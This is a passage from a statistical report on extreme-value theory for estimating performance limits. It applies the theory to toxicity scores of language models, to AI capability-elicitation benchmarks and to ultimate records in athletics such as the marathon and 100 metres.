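Shapes around 0.9 also cannot be literally correct, because they imply a tail with no upper limit and a Detoxify score cannot exceed 1. In the full run, with the threshold at the 95th percentile, the four shapes lay between 0.91 and 1.21, and the GPD failed the goodness-of-fit test for three of the models. When Zhou raised the threshold to the 99th percentile, the estimated shape for Mistral-Nemo fell to −1.01, with an interval from −1.20 to −0.75, so the fitted tail for the same set of scores changed from very heavy to one that ends abruptly.

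Zhou traces both results to the cap. Most continuations are harmless. In the pilot, even the worst tenth of Qwen's had a mean score of 0.02. The 95th percentile is therefore close to 0, and a few scores near 1 are so far above it that they look like part of a long tail. Above the 99th percentile, scores near 1 make up much more of the sample. About 14 percent of Mistral-Nemo's scores above that percentile were above 0.9, and 9 percent were above 0.95.

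The pile-up comes from the way the classifier produces its scores. Detoxify first computes an unbounded number ℓ, called the logit, and then converts it to a score

s = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)).

This curve flattens near the top. A logit of 3 becomes a score of 0.953, 5 becomes 0.993 and 7 becomes 0.999. Zhou prints three very different continuations by Mistral-Nemo (a fictional threat, a sports rant and a quoted argument) that scored 0.9956, 0.9951 and 0.9978. Their logits are about 5.4, 5.3 and 6.1, so a logit gap of 0.8 becomes a score gap of less than 0.003.

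To explain the fitted value, Zhou considers an extreme case in which a fixed share of scores equals the cap B exactly. As the threshold u rises towards B, the ordinary scores drop out of the tail, and the share of exceedances at exactly B approaches 1. A GPD cannot place positive probability on a single point, so the usual fitting methods give estimates that approach ξ = −1, a uniform distribution from u to B. The reported −1.01 lies in the range where the likelihood has no maximum, so it is presumably just the value at which the program stopped.

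Such a fit would put the endpoint at about 1, which is the cap. The same would happen on a benchmark where many teams scored 98 or 99 percent. The twelve scores are far below their cap, but they also gave ξ = −1 under the usual restriction because there were so few of them. Scores piled up near the cap and small samples can therefore each produce a fitted shape near −1, even when there is no limit below the cap.

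### What the logit does to an endpoint

Zhou undoes the squeezing by converting each score s back to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), and fitting the GPD to the logits. At the 99th percentile, the fits for all four models then passed the goodness-of-fit test, with shape parameters ξ between −0.18 and 0.00. Zhou concludes that the tails are light, with ξ close to 0.

A short derivation shows why the logit tends to produce this result. Suppose the chance of a score above s falls like (1 − s)^α as s approaches 1. Near 1, the logit ℓ is approximately −log(1 − s), so 1 − s is about e^(−ℓ), and the chance of exceeding ℓ is about e^(−αℓ). This is an exponential tail, which has ξ = 0 whatever the value of α. Before the transform, α determined the shape, −1/α; afterwards it determines the scale of the exponential, 1/α.

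The logit transform is a sensible fix for comparing toxicity, but it rules out an endpoint below 1, which is what a benchmark analysis is meant to test for. The logit sends 1 to infinity, so a shape of 0 on the new scale means that scores can get arbitrarily close to the cap. The fitted model then describes how quickly scores thin out as they approach 1.

If toxicity scores had a limit below the cap, ξ would be negative on both the original and logit scales. For example, if scores could not exceed 0.8, their logits could not exceed 1.39. Two of Zhou's intervals for ξ on the logit scale lie entirely below zero, including Mistral-Nemo's, which runs from −0.27 to −0.09. But these intervals are poor evidence of a limit on toxicity. Mistral-Nemo had already produced scores above 0.997, and a GPD fitted to normally distributed data also tends to have a slightly negative ξ, even though the normal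 distribution has no upper limit.

The transform keeps an estimated endpoint from exceeding 100 percent. The table shows the best-fitting endpoints for the five team scores above 70 when the analyst fixes the shape in advance.

| Fixed ξ | Endpoint fitted to percentages | Endpoint fitted to logits |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 81 | 81 |
| −0.2 | 95 | 89 |
| −0.1 | 119 | 97 |
| 0 | None | 100 |

An endpoint of 97 looks more reasonable than 119, but the improvement comes entirely from the choice of scale. The likelihood has no peak on the logit scale either, so the shape is still undetermined.

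### A difference at one threshold in five

Zhou used logits to compare all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At four of them, no pair qualified as different. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B did qualify, because they passed the first four checks, their shapes differed by 0.139 and their intervals did not overlap. A study that tested only that threshold would therefore have reported a difference between the two models.

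Zhou then estimated the shapes at thresholds from the 70th to the 98.5th percentile. Each model's estimate wandered as the threshold moved, with a standard deviation between 0.11 and 0.19, so moving the threshold can by itself produce a gap of 0.139. The stability check rejects the pair. (Zhou writes that Qwen's estimate changed by more than 0.05 on both sides, but the reported values at the 97th and 99th percentiles are 0.008 and −0.004, so the failure must come from the 95th.)

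After the stability check, no pair passed at any threshold, but this is weak evidence that the shapes are equal. At the 99th percentile, which Zhou chose for the main comparison after seeing the fits, only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had means similar enough to compare. Their shapes differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10. This threshold leaves 300 exceedances (1% of 30,000), fewer than Zhou's minimum of 500. With that many, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08, so the true difference could be zero or 0.2.

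Zhou also rescored the continuations by how improbable they were under a second language model, a measure with no cap. The GPD failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model. Many of the highest values came from stray program code, boilerplate and template text rather than ordinary prose, so the tail mixed several populations, which no transform of the scores can fix.

### How many exceedances a comparison needs

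Zhou turns Smith's large-sample standard error into a sample-size formula. To detect a difference Δξ between two models with 80 percent probability, using a test at the 5 percent level, each model needs at least

k = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 + ξ)²/(Δξ)²

exceedances, where ξ is the average of the two shapes. For a difference of 0.10 around ξ = 0, this gives about 1,570 exceedances per model, or 31,400 prompts with the threshold at the 95th percentile. Halving the difference quadruples both numbers.

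Suppose that teams' scores have a shape parameter of −0.4 on one AI model and −0.2 on another, with a mean excess of 4.8 points on both. The endpoints are then about 17 and 29 points above the threshold, a difference that a regulator would care about. Detecting it would take about 190 exceedances per model, or about 460 teams per model if five in twelve clear the threshold.

The formula gives a minimum because Zhou's rule is stricter than the test the formula assumes. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances, the rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only 46 percent of the time. The detection rate reached 80 percent when the true difference was about 0.15.

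Zhou lists several limits of the study. It covers one set of prompts, four models and two ways of scoring, and its stability tolerance of 0.05 is a rule of thumb. So far, only simulations, not real data, have shown that the study's decision rule can accept a true difference. Zhou also warns that changing the scale and then the threshold after a failed test could produce a spurious positive result in another study, although here each step made a positive result less likely.

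### Noise in a 200-question score

Detoxify gives the same text the same score every time, but a score on 200 questions varies by chance. For a score near 78 percent, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22/200), or about 2.9 percentage points.

Rounding to the nearest half point matters much less, adding an error with a standard deviation of only 0.14 points. But it produces ties, which a continuous distribution rules out. Analysts of athletics records spread the tied values out to deal with this.

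Sampling noise accounts for only about a tenth of the variance among all twelve scores, but it matters far more at the top. The best five scores span 6 points, from 72 to 78. If five teams all had a true rate of 75 percent and each was tested on its own 200 questions, their scores would span about 7 points on average. In practice all the teams answer the same questions, and a hard set lowers every team's score, so some of the noise cancels when we compare teams. With a correlation of 0.5 between the noise in any two teams' scores, the average span would be about 5 points. The endpoint estimates depended on the spacing of the five exceedances, which chance alone could explain.

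### The best score is partly luck

A score is a true success rate plus noise that averages zero. Teams with good luck are more likely to come first, so the noise in the best score is positive on average. The best observed score therefore tends to exceed the best true success rate, an error known as winner's bias.

*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves that if the noise variances of the candidates' scores add up to V, the winner's score is overstated by at most c√V on average, where c depends on how the noise in different scores is related. For the twelve scores, √V is about 11.3 points if we calculate the variances from the observed scores.

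| Noise in different teams' scores | c | c for 12 teams | Largest possible bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related in any way | √((M − 1)/M) | 0.96 | 10.9 |
| Never negatively correlated | (M − 1)/M | 0.92 | 10.4 |
| Independent | √((M − 1)/(2M)) | 0.68 | 7.7 |

These are worst cases over every possible kind of noise, and ordinary test noise causes much smaller errors. If the true rates equaled the twelve observed scores and the noise were normal and independent, the best score on a repeat test would average 79.3, 1.3 points too high. If the top five teams all had a true rate of 75, the best score would average about 3.6 points too high, so a best score of 78 would be unsurprising.

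Viakhirev and colleagues also measured the bias in a setting close to elicitation. They ran one 7-billion-parameter model in eight configurations, which varied the sampling temperature, whether the prompt contained worked examples and whether the model reasoned step by step. They treated each configuration's accuracy on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as its true accuracy, and repeatedly drew small tests from those questions. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the highest score was on average 3.09 points above the best true accuracy, against a theoretical maximum of 14.86. When each configuration instead answered its own eight of the 64 questions, the overstatement rose to 18.87 points.

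A regulator who commissions twelve teams should therefore test them all on the same questions. Retesting the winner on fresh questions would remove the bias from its score, though the winner may still not be the best team. With the 64 shared questions, the winner's true accuracy averaged 0.44 points below the best configuration's.

### Estimating an endpoint from noisy scores

An endpoint estimate needs more than a corrected best score, because noise also distorts the rest of the tail. *Extreme Value Inference with Measurement Error* (Yue, Martinez Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for earthquakes at the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands, whose recorded magnitudes are imprecise. Observations usually become rarer towards the top, so noise pushes more of them up across a threshold than down. This inflates the number of recorded exceedances and makes the fit look more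 precise than it is.

In simulations by Yue and colleagues, the true shape ξ was −0.15 and the true scale was 0.6. A GPD fit that ignored the noise underestimated ξ and overestimated the scale, and both errors grew as the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.1 to 0.4. Underestimating ξ lowers the estimated endpoint and overestimating the scale raises it, so the net effect is hard to predict. Modelling the true values and the noise together improved the estimates at the two higher noise levels, but not consistently at the lowest. If the shape for the twelve scores is −0.2, their noise is about half the fitted scale, a ratio between those of the middle and highest noise levels in the simulations.

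Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so the observed scores have no upper endpoint even if the true scores do. The largest of n noise terms with standard deviation σ grows roughly like σ√(2 ln n), so the best observed score keeps rising as more teams take part.

Goldenshluger and Tsybakov (2004), in *Estimating the endpoint of a distribution*, proposed estimators for normal noise and for noise with a fixed bound. Brunel, Klusowski and Yang (2018), in *Estimation of convex supports from noisy measurements*, extend the normal case. When σ is known, they subtract the expected drift:

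estimated endpoint = best observed score − σ√(2 ln n).

With σ = 2.9 and n = 12, the correction is 6.5 points and the estimated endpoint is 71.5, below all five exceedances. This is possible if all five teams were lucky, but the formula is meant for large n and overcorrects here. Brunel and colleagues give a more accurate correction for when the chance of a true score within t of the endpoint is proportional to t^α and α is known. With this correction, the estimated endpoint is 72.7 if α = 1 and 75.1 if α = 5. Since ξ = −1/α, this estimate also depends on the shape.

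The error of the refined estimate shrinks like 1/√(ln n), so halving it means raising the number of teams, n, to the fourth power, from 12 to about 20,700. Halving it again would take about 2 × 10^17 teams. Brunel and colleagues think no estimator can do substantially better in general, although they note that Goldenshluger and Tsybakov proved their lower bound only for a modified version of the problem.

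An analyst who assumes the shape of the distribution can estimate the endpoint much more accurately. Schneeweiss (2003), in *Estimating the endpoint of a uniform distribution under normal measurement errors*, treats true values that are uniform up to the endpoint, with normal noise of known variance. The noise smooths the sharp edge that usually invalidates standard maximum-likelihood theory, so the theory applies and the error shrinks like 1/√n. The gain depends on the assumption of a uniform distribution, which twelve scores are too few to confirm.

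Bounded noise also lets the error shrink faster as the sample size n grows. If the noise never exceeds r, the analyst can subtract r from the best score. Aarts, Groeneboom and Jongbloed, in *Estimating the upper support point in deconvolution*, report Goldenshluger and Tsybakov's finding that this estimator's error shrinks like n^(−1/(a + b + 2)), where a and b are the powers at which the densities of the true scores and of the noise fall to zero at their upper ends. Benchmark noise is bounded, but the bound is too large to be useful. A team with a true rate of 78 percent could, with enough luck, get every question right, so r is 22 points, and subtracting it from a best score of 78 would put the estimated endpoint at 56.

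Hall and Simar (2002), in *Estimating a changepoint, boundary, or frontier in the presence of observation error*, consider noise that is small compared with the spread of the true values. Ignoring this noise usually leads to an error of order σ in the estimated endpoint. They reduce the error to order σ² by finding the point where the density of the observed values falls most steeply. Suppose the true scores are spread evenly up to the endpoint, where their density drops to zero. Noise turns that drop into a slope, which is steepest exactly at the endpoint if the noise is symmetric with a single peak at zero.

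The estimate is slightly off if the true density is not flat. For normal noise, Hall and Simar show that the leading error is σ² times the relative slope of the density at the endpoint. With σ = 2.9 points and a density that falls by 5 percent per point, the estimate is about 0.4 points too low. The method also requires the density to be positive at the endpoint, as it is when ξ = −1. When ξ is between −1 and 0, the density fades to zero, so there is no sudden drop to find. Twelve scores are also far too few to show where a density is steepest.

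Hall and Simar add that the endpoint generally cannot be identified, even with unlimited data, unless the error distribution is known. In *Endpoint estimation for observations with normal measurement errors*, Leng, Peng and colleagues (2018) assume normal noise and estimate its standard deviation together with the endpoint. They use this method to estimate the limit of the human long jump. Benchmark analysts have an advantage because the number of questions and the success rate largely determine the noise.

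The size of that noise depends on the true rate, so the noise is not simply additive. Its standard error falls from 2.9 points at a true rate of 78 percent to 1.5 points at 95 percent and zero at 100 percent. *Shape without scale* (Qi, 2026) examines errors that vary with the true value in a way the analyst does not fully know, using the example of near-misses in road traffic. In that setting, the analyst can still identify the shape of the tail but not the rate of dangerous events. In one constructed pair of cases, dangerous events are 78 percent more common in one than in the other, yet the observations have exactly the same distribution.

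For a benchmark we know the form of the error, but scores on a 200-question test determine only the first 200 moments of the distribution of true success rates (the averages of the rate, its square, its cube and so on), however many teams take it. If the true rates vary continuously, there is always another distribution that has the same 200 moments but includes a tiny share of perfect teams. Strictly speaking, then, even scores from infinitely many teams could not rule out an endpoint of 100.

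Longer tests reduce the noise, but slowly. At a score of 78 percent, a standard error of 1 point requires about 1,700 questions. Pere, Ilmonen and Viitasaari (2025), in *Moment Estimator-Based Extreme Quantile Estimation with Erroneous Observations*, find that estimates of extreme quantiles are especially sensitive to errors when ξ is zero or negative, and that errors which shrink as the sample grows can still spoil the estimate if they shrink too slowly. In a short tail, the top observations get closer together as the sample grows, so the errors have to shrink faster than the gaps between those observations. A study that recruits more teams would therefore also need more questions.

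## Ultimate records in the 100 metres and the marathon

Athletics records can test an estimated endpoint, unlike the twelve invented scores. In 2006 John Einmahl and Jan Magnus, two econometricians in the Netherlands, estimated the best possible performances in 28 events, and athletes have had twenty years to beat those estimates. The men's marathon world record fell below the estimated limit within about two years and is now more than four and a half minutes below it.

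*Records in Athletics Through Extreme-Value Theory* (Einmahl and Magnus, 2008) covers fourteen events each for men and women. Most earlier attempts to predict an ultimate record had extrapolated the history of the world record. Einmahl and Magnus instead used only the distribution of top athletes' personal bests, with each athlete counted once. The ultimate record is the upper endpoint of that distribution, given the knowledge, equipment and drug laws of the time. The endpoint of the elicitation teams' scores is conditional in much the same way.

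The working paper attracted press coverage in 2006. According to Tilburg University, where both men worked, the analysis of 970 male sprinters gave a limit of 9.29 seconds for the 100 metres, almost half a second below the record of 9.77. The marathon data covered 1,546 men, who could hope to take no more than 49 seconds off the record of 2:04:55 that Paul Tergat had set in Berlin in 2003. That puts the limit at 2:04:06. (For women the marathon limit was almost nine minutes below the record.)

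The published estimates are the same. *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory* (Gruisen, 2017) reprints them alongside new ones. The reprinted estimates include 9.29 seconds for the men's 100 metres, with a fitted shape parameter ξ of −0.11, and 2:04:06 for the men's marathon, with a ξ of −0.27.

Einmahl and Magnus gave limits for only 21 of the 28 events. The men's and women's pole vault data did not satisfy the condition that the theory requires. In five other events, including the long jump, they could not rule out a shape parameter of zero or above, so they had no good evidence of a finite endpoint.

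### Preparing the data

Extreme-value theory describes the largest values, but the best running time is the smallest. Einmahl and Magnus therefore converted times to speeds, so that 10.00 seconds for 100 metres becomes 36 km/h, then converted the estimated endpoint back to a time.

Official sprint times come in hundredths of a second, so many athletes share the same one, and a fit that takes these ties literally can jump when the threshold passes a cluster. Einmahl and Magnus spread tied times evenly over the interval that rounds to the shared value. If m athletes share a time t, the j-th of them gets

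t − 0.005 + 0.01 × (2j − 1)/(2m), for j = 1, …, m.

The adjustment spreads tied times evenly across the rounding interval, so four men tied on 10.00 seconds would get 9.99625, 9.99875, 10.00125 and 10.00375. A time that only one man has run does not change. On a 200-question benchmark, the interval would be half a percentage point wide, and two teams tied on 75 percent would get 74.875 and 75.125. The adjustment removes the ties but adds no information about who was better.

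### The moment estimator

Einmahl and Magnus estimated ξ by maximum likelihood and with the moment estimator, which Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan introduced in 1989. The moment estimator works whether ξ is positive or negative, and it needs only two averages. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (Einmahl and He, 2025) uses the same estimator.

Take the (k + 1)th best observation as the threshold u, and let X_1, …, X_k be the k observations above it. Compute the mean of their log excesses and the mean of the squares:

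M₁ = mean of log(X_i/u), M₂ = mean of [log(X_i/u)]².

Then set

V = 1/[2(1 − M₁²/M₂)]

and estimate the shape as

ξ = M₁ + (1 − V).

If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and the log excesses are approximately exponential with mean ξ, so the M₁ term estimates ξ directly. For exponential data, M₂ is twice M₁², so V equals 1 and the other term is zero.

The 1 − V term deals with short tails. When there is a finite endpoint, the log excesses shrink towards zero as the threshold approaches it, so M₁ becomes negligible. The log excesses then approximately follow a GPD. If its scale is s, its mean is s/(1 − ξ) and its mean square is 2s²/[(1 − ξ)(1 − 2ξ)], which gives

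M₁²/M₂ = (1 − 2ξ)/[2(1 − ξ)].

The scale has cancelled. Subtracting both sides from 1 leaves 1/[2(1 − ξ)] on the right, so V = 1 − ξ and ξ = 1 − V. The estimator therefore calculates the shape from the ratio M₁²/M₂, which is 0.5 for exponential excesses and 0.75 for uniform ones. The ratio approaches 1 when the excesses are all nearly equal.

The endpoint formula u − σ/ξ also needs a scale. Since M₁ estimates s/(1 − ξ), the scale of the log excesses is about M₁V. Multiplying by u converts this to the units of the data, so σ = uM₁V and

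estimated endpoint = u(1 − M₁V/ξ).

The analyst still has to choose k. Einmahl and Magnus plotted the estimates of ξ against k and looked for the first range of k where the estimates were stable. Gruisen calls this choice a semi-subjective judgement. In his own analysis of the men's 100 metres, that range was from k = 175 to k = 475.

### An endpoint below the best score

For the twelve scores with k = 5, the threshold is again 70. The logarithms of 78/70, 76/70, 75/70, 73/70 and 72/70 are 0.108, 0.082, 0.069, 0.042 and 0.028. Their mean M₁ is 0.0659 and their mean square M₂ is 0.00516, so M₁²/M₂ is 0.842 and V is 3.17. The estimated shape is 0.07 + 1 − 3.17, or about −2.1. The estimated endpoint is

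70 × (1 + 0.0659 × 3.17/2.11) = 76.9,

which is impossible, because one team has already scored 78.

Unlike maximum likelihood, the moment estimator can put the endpoint below an observed score, because it uses the best score only as one of five numbers in two averages. The estimated endpoint is roughly 1 + 1/|ξ| mean excesses above the threshold, or about 1.5 for a shape ξ of −2.1. The best score, 78, is 1.67 mean excesses above the threshold, so any estimated shape below about −1.5 puts the endpoint below that score.

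The estimated shape is so negative partly because five observations tend to understate the spread of the distribution they came from. The ordinary method of moments gave −1.52 for the same five excesses. Most of the difference arises because that calculation divided the sum of squared deviations by four, the usual small-sample correction, whereas the moment estimator in effect divides by five.

The same problem can occur with other data. Suppose five log excesses are evenly spaced, in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, as we would expect from a uniform distribution, whose true shape is −1. Leaving aside the small M₁ term, the estimated shape is −1.75 and the estimated endpoint is 4.71, below the largest excess. The estimated endpoint is also too low for any larger number of evenly spaced excesses, but the gap becomes trivial as the number grows. With 100 excesses, the estimated shape is −1.03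 and the estimated endpoint is only half a percent below the largest excess.

Changing k does not solve the problem with the twelve scores. For k from 3 to 11, the estimated endpoint ranges from 68.7 (at k = 11) to 77.9 (at k = 4), and at k = 2 it is 78.3. Yet Einmahl and He's large-sample formula for independent data from one distribution gives a standard error of only 1.2 points at k = 5. An analyst who didn't notice that the estimate contradicts the best score might report 76.9 as fairly precise.

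Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana (2011), in *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics*, met the same problem with much larger samples. They simulated between 100 and 5,000 observations from distributions with shapes of −0.1 and −0.3, and found that endpoint estimates behaved erratically. Their remedy is to report the sample maximum whenever the estimate falls below it. The estimates were still erratic after this correction, but far worse without it. For the twelve scores, the correction gives an endpoint of exactly 78. (The estimator of Fraga Alves and colleagues avoids the contradiction, because its endpoint always exceeds the maximum.)

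Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues fitted a GEV distribution to data on 340 male indoor long jumpers. Their printed parameters imply an endpoint of about 8.2 metres, although the best jump in the data was 8.79 metres. A true maximum of the likelihood could not exclude that jump, so the fitting program presumably stopped at some other point. The researchers report the corrected endpoint, 8.79 metres, and describe such results as slightly problematic. The GEV distribution also failed a goodness-of-fit test in all six events they studied.

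### What happened to the marathon limit

Haile Gebrselassie beat the estimated men's marathon limit of 2:04:06 on 28 September 2008, when he ran 2:03:59 in Berlin. The journal version of the paper came out the same year. The table lists some of the official records set since.

| Runner | Date | Record | Faster than the limit by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haile Gebrselassie | September 2008 | 2:03:59 | 0:07 |
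| Dennis Kimetto | 2014 | 2:02:57 | 1:09 |
| Eliud Kipchoge | September 2018 | 2:01:39 | 2:27 |
| Eliud Kipchoge | September 2022 | 2:01:09 | 2:57 |
| Kelvin Kiptum | October 2023 | 2:00:35 | 3:31 |
| Sabastian Sawe | April 2026 | 1:59:30 | 4:36 |

Sawe's run in London on 26 April 2026 was the first record-eligible marathon under two hours. According to World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026), it took 65 seconds off Kiptum's time, more than the total improvement of 49 seconds that Einmahl and Magnus had thought possible. Yomif Kejelcha finished in 1:59:41 and Jacob Kiplimo in 2:00:28, so all three men beat Einmahl and Magnus's estimated limit by more than three and a half minutes.

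The old limit is now an ordinary time for a leading runner. A runner who matched it would not have won the Berlin Marathon in any year from 2022 to 2025. The Valencia Marathon of December 2026 produced no men's record, but the winner still ran 2:03:11 (World Athletics, *Ngetich wins marathon debut, Deriba takes title in Valencia*, 2026).

Einmahl and Magnus also rated how hard each existing record would be to beat. They estimated Q, the number of athletes expected to beat the record in a new sample of the same size from the same distribution, and reported e^(−Q). A rating near 1 means that hardly anyone is expected to beat the record. Gruisen reprints their rating of 0.95, or a Q of about 0.05, for the men's marathon record as of October 2007, Gebrselassie's 2:04:26. Gebrselassie beat it himself less than a year later.

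His improvement shows a weakness in using one personal best per athlete. This method treats each athlete's best time so far as final, but athletes already in the sample can get faster. Elicitation teams can improve too, and a team that scored 78 percent this month may well score higher next month with the same model.

Most of the other limits still stand. In May 2017, when Gruisen compared all 21 with the records of the day, only the men's marathon limit had been broken. This is limited evidence that the limits are accurate, because later records can show that a limit was too strict but not that it was too loose. If Einmahl and Magnus had put the 100 metres limit at 8 seconds, it would still stand too.

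### The defence of the estimate

The estimate can be defended as conditional. The 2006 working paper defined the ultimate record as what was possible with the shoes, suits, training knowledge and drug laws of the day. If those conditions changed, a faster marathon does not contradict the estimate. According to *Mathematics Gone Wild* (EPelle, 2006), a sceptical blog post about the press coverage, Einmahl also conceded that extraordinary performances could overturn the results, and gave Bob Beamon's long jump of 8.90 metres in 1968 as an example.

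Conditions did change, most visibly in footwear. Shoes with a new design went on sale in 2017, and *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) also uses extreme-value theory to look for their effect on top performances from 2001 to 2019. It finds that the shoes raised the probability of a new men's marathon record in 2021 by 10 percent. It also estimates that the probability of an official time under two hours would exceed 10 percent only by 2025. One race cannot verify a probability, but this forecast at least allowed for the result in London.

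But shoes cannot explain the whole failure, because Kimetto beat the limit by 69 seconds in 2014, three years before the new shoes appeared. The remaining 3 minutes 27 seconds came afterwards, and nobody can tell from the records alone how much of that was due to the shoes.

The published abstract also makes the defence harder. In 2006 the ultimate record meant what was possible "now", but in 2008 Einmahl and Magnus described it as what was possible "in the near future", given present conditions. Gebrselassie ran 2:03:59 that September, which is hard to call a different era of running.

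Sampling error better explains the early breach. The record beat the point estimate of 2:04:06 by seven seconds, or about 0.1 percent of a marathon time. Gruisen repeated the analysis in 2017 with personal bests from 2,223 men and estimated a limit of 1:59:55, with a 95 percent interval from 1:57:00 to 2:02:09. If the earlier estimate was about as uncertain, even Kimetto's record was compatible with it. But an estimate that uncertain would not have justified telling runners that they could improve by at most 49 seconds.

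Sawe and Kejelcha have also beaten Gruisen's estimate of 1:59:55, although their times are well inside his interval. The fitted shape ξ had moved from −0.27 to −0.17. The endpoint lies about 1 + 1/|ξ| mean excesses above the threshold, so that change alone increases the distance to the endpoint by almost half.

The defence therefore limits the estimate to the conditions of its time, without indicating how long those conditions will last. Nobody could have predicted better shoes from the personal bests of 2005. And if every broken limit counts as proof that conditions had changed, no result could count against an estimate. To make the claim testable, the analyst would have to list the conditions beforehand, in enough detail that others could tell whether they still held.

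This matters more for AI elicitation than for running, where twenty years of progress took less than 5 percent off the record. If a regulator specified the permitted tools, the budget and the date, an endpoint fitted to the twelve teams would have a clear meaning. But people using better methods next year would be a different population, so that endpoint would not describe what the model might do in their hands.

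### A slower limit for the 100 metres

Usain Bolt lowered the men's 100 metres record to 9.58 seconds in 2009, still 0.29 seconds above the estimated limit of 9.29. His record still stood when Einmahl and He returned to the question in February 2025. Later estimates of the limit were higher. Einmahl and Smeets (2011), in *Ultimate 100m world records through extreme-value theory*, used personal bests from January 1991 to June 2008 and estimated 9.51 seconds. Gruisen estimated 9.55 in 2017, and Einmahl and He estimated 9.56.

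The estimated limit became 0.27 seconds slower while the sprinters became faster. Between the data of Einmahl and Magnus and those of Einmahl and He, the best time improved from 9.78 to 9.58 seconds, and the 970th best athlete's time from 10.30 to 10.09. The first estimate was probably too low. Changing conditions are a poor explanation. Stricter drug testing could in principle have slowed the limit, but it would be strange for it to do so while times improved by a fifth of a second.

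The shape parameter again accounts for much of the disagreement. Einmahl and Magnus estimated it at −0.11, Einmahl and He at about −0.20 and Gruisen at −0.29. With the same threshold and mean excess, these estimates would put the endpoint about 10, 6 and 4.4 mean excesses above the threshold. Careful statisticians applied the same method to similar data, and their limits were too strict for the marathon and probably too loose for the 100 metres.

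Einmahl and He had far more data, with 25,244 annual best times run by 5,618 men from 1991 to 2023, up to five per athlete. From the fastest 5 percent, they estimated an endpoint of 37.72 km/h, or 9.54 seconds. To reduce the dependence on k, the number of top times used, they repeated the calculation with every share from 3 to 7 percent and took the median, 9.56 seconds. The median of the 95 percent lower confidence bounds was 9.49 seconds.

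They present the point estimate more cautiously than the 2006 publicity did. They describe 9.56 as a 50 percent lower bound, so someone may well beat it, and suggest the bound of 9.49 as the prudent figure. The old estimate of 9.29 is well below that bound.

Einmahl and He also show how the endpoint can be read off a graph. For a negative shape, their approximation is

speed ≈ endpoint − (σ/|ξ|) × (rank/k)^|ξ|,

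where rank 1 is the fastest time. If one plots speed against rank raised to the power |ξ|, the points should lie on a straight line, and the line meets rank 0 at the endpoint. Their points do follow such a line closely.

The formula also shows how far an estimate extrapolates beyond the data. With ξ = −0.2 and about 1,260 exceedances, the term for the fastest time is 1,260^(−0.2), or 0.24. The fastest time should therefore lie about three quarters of the way from the threshold to the endpoint, which leaves the sprint estimate to extrapolate over the last quarter. An estimate from five team scores with the same shape would have to extrapolate over almost three quarters of the distance, because the term for five exceedances is 0.72.

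### Differences between athletes

The data include several times per athlete, and a fast man contributes several fast ones, so the times are not draws from one common distribution. Einmahl and He therefore give each athlete his own distribution, with its own limit, and treat his times as independent draws from it. In the University of Amsterdam's *The ultimate 100 meter records* (2025), Einmahl explains that each athlete has a theoretical best possible time, and that the ultimate record is the lowest of these across all the top athletes.

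The quantity λ(1) measures how much athletes differ. Each of the 1,000 fastest times has a share, which is the fraction of the same man's other times that are also among the 1,000 fastest. The average of these shares is the estimate of λ(1). If all the athletes were equally good, it would be about 0.04, because 1,000 times are about 4 percent of the total. The estimate for men is 0.63, so the leading times come largely from a small group who run such times repeatedly.

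These differences make the endpoint estimate more precise. Suppose each time has a probability p of beating a high threshold. The count of times that beat it has a variance equal to the sum of p(1 − p). If p is small and the same for everyone, this variance is almost as large as the expected count, k. But if Bolt nearly always beats the threshold and most others almost never do, nearly every p is close to 0 or 1 and the count hardly varies. In general, the variance is about k(1 − λ(1)), which is 63 percent lower than k when λ(1) = 0.63.

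The endpoint estimate also depends on how far the times exceed the threshold, so its precision improves less. Einmahl and He find that its variance is about 35 percent lower than the formula for identical athletes implies. This lowers the standard error by about a fifth, the same reduction that about 50 percent more observations would give. Their sample is 26 times as large as Einmahl and Magnus's, so most of the added precision probably comes from the extra data.

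### Several runs per elicitation team

An elicitation study could copy this design. A regulator could collect 60 scores by asking each of the twelve teams for five independent attempts instead of one best score, then check whether the top scores keep coming from the same teams. If they do, another attempt by a weak team adds little, and the money is better spent on recruiting new teams.

The gain in precision would not carry over so easily. Einmahl and He can treat their athletes as given because the public lists contain nearly every leading sprinter, so the best limit among the listed men is close to the best limit among all men. The twelve elicitation teams, however, are a small sample of the possible teams. We could use a thousand attempts from each to estimate what these twelve can do, but not what a thirteenth team with a better idea could do.

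If the teams are a random sample, differences between them make the results less certain. Suppose each team makes five attempts and λ(1) is again 0.63. The variance of the number of attempts above a high threshold is then about 3.5 times (1 + 4 × 0.63) what it would be for 60 unrelated attempts. For a fixed list of teams, the same λ(1) would reduce the variance by 63 percent. An analyst who used the sprint study's narrower interval for randomly sampled teams would therefore understate the uncertainty.

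The attempts would also have to be comparable. Einmahl and He assume that all of one athlete's times come from the same distribution, which is only roughly true of annual bests over a career. It would be less true of a team's attempts if each built on lessons from the last. Attempts by separate groups within the team, each starting from scratch, would fit the assumption better. Running the same finished system five times would not help, because the scores would differ only through randomness in the model's answers.

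## The longest human life: an endpoint estimate without a shape estimate

Maximum likelihood and the moment estimator both calculate an upper endpoint from an estimate of the shape parameter ξ, and five exceedances are too few to estimate ξ. Fraga Alves and Neves proposed a formula that doesn't need an estimate of ξ, designed for distributions with ξ = 0 and a finite endpoint. With Pedro Rosário, they extended it to all short-tailed distributions and tried it on the lifetimes of the oldest women on record. The estimated endpoint depends on how much of the sample one counts as the tail. Researchers who study the limits of human life have this problem even with tens of thousands of observations, and they disagree about whether a limit exists.

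### The best score plus an average gap

Write X_(1) for the best score, X_(2) for the second best and so on. For a chosen k, the estimate is

X_(1) + Σ a_i [X_(k+1) − X_(k+1+i)], summed over i = 0, …, k − 1,

with weights

a_i = log[(k + i + 1)/(k + i)] / log 2.

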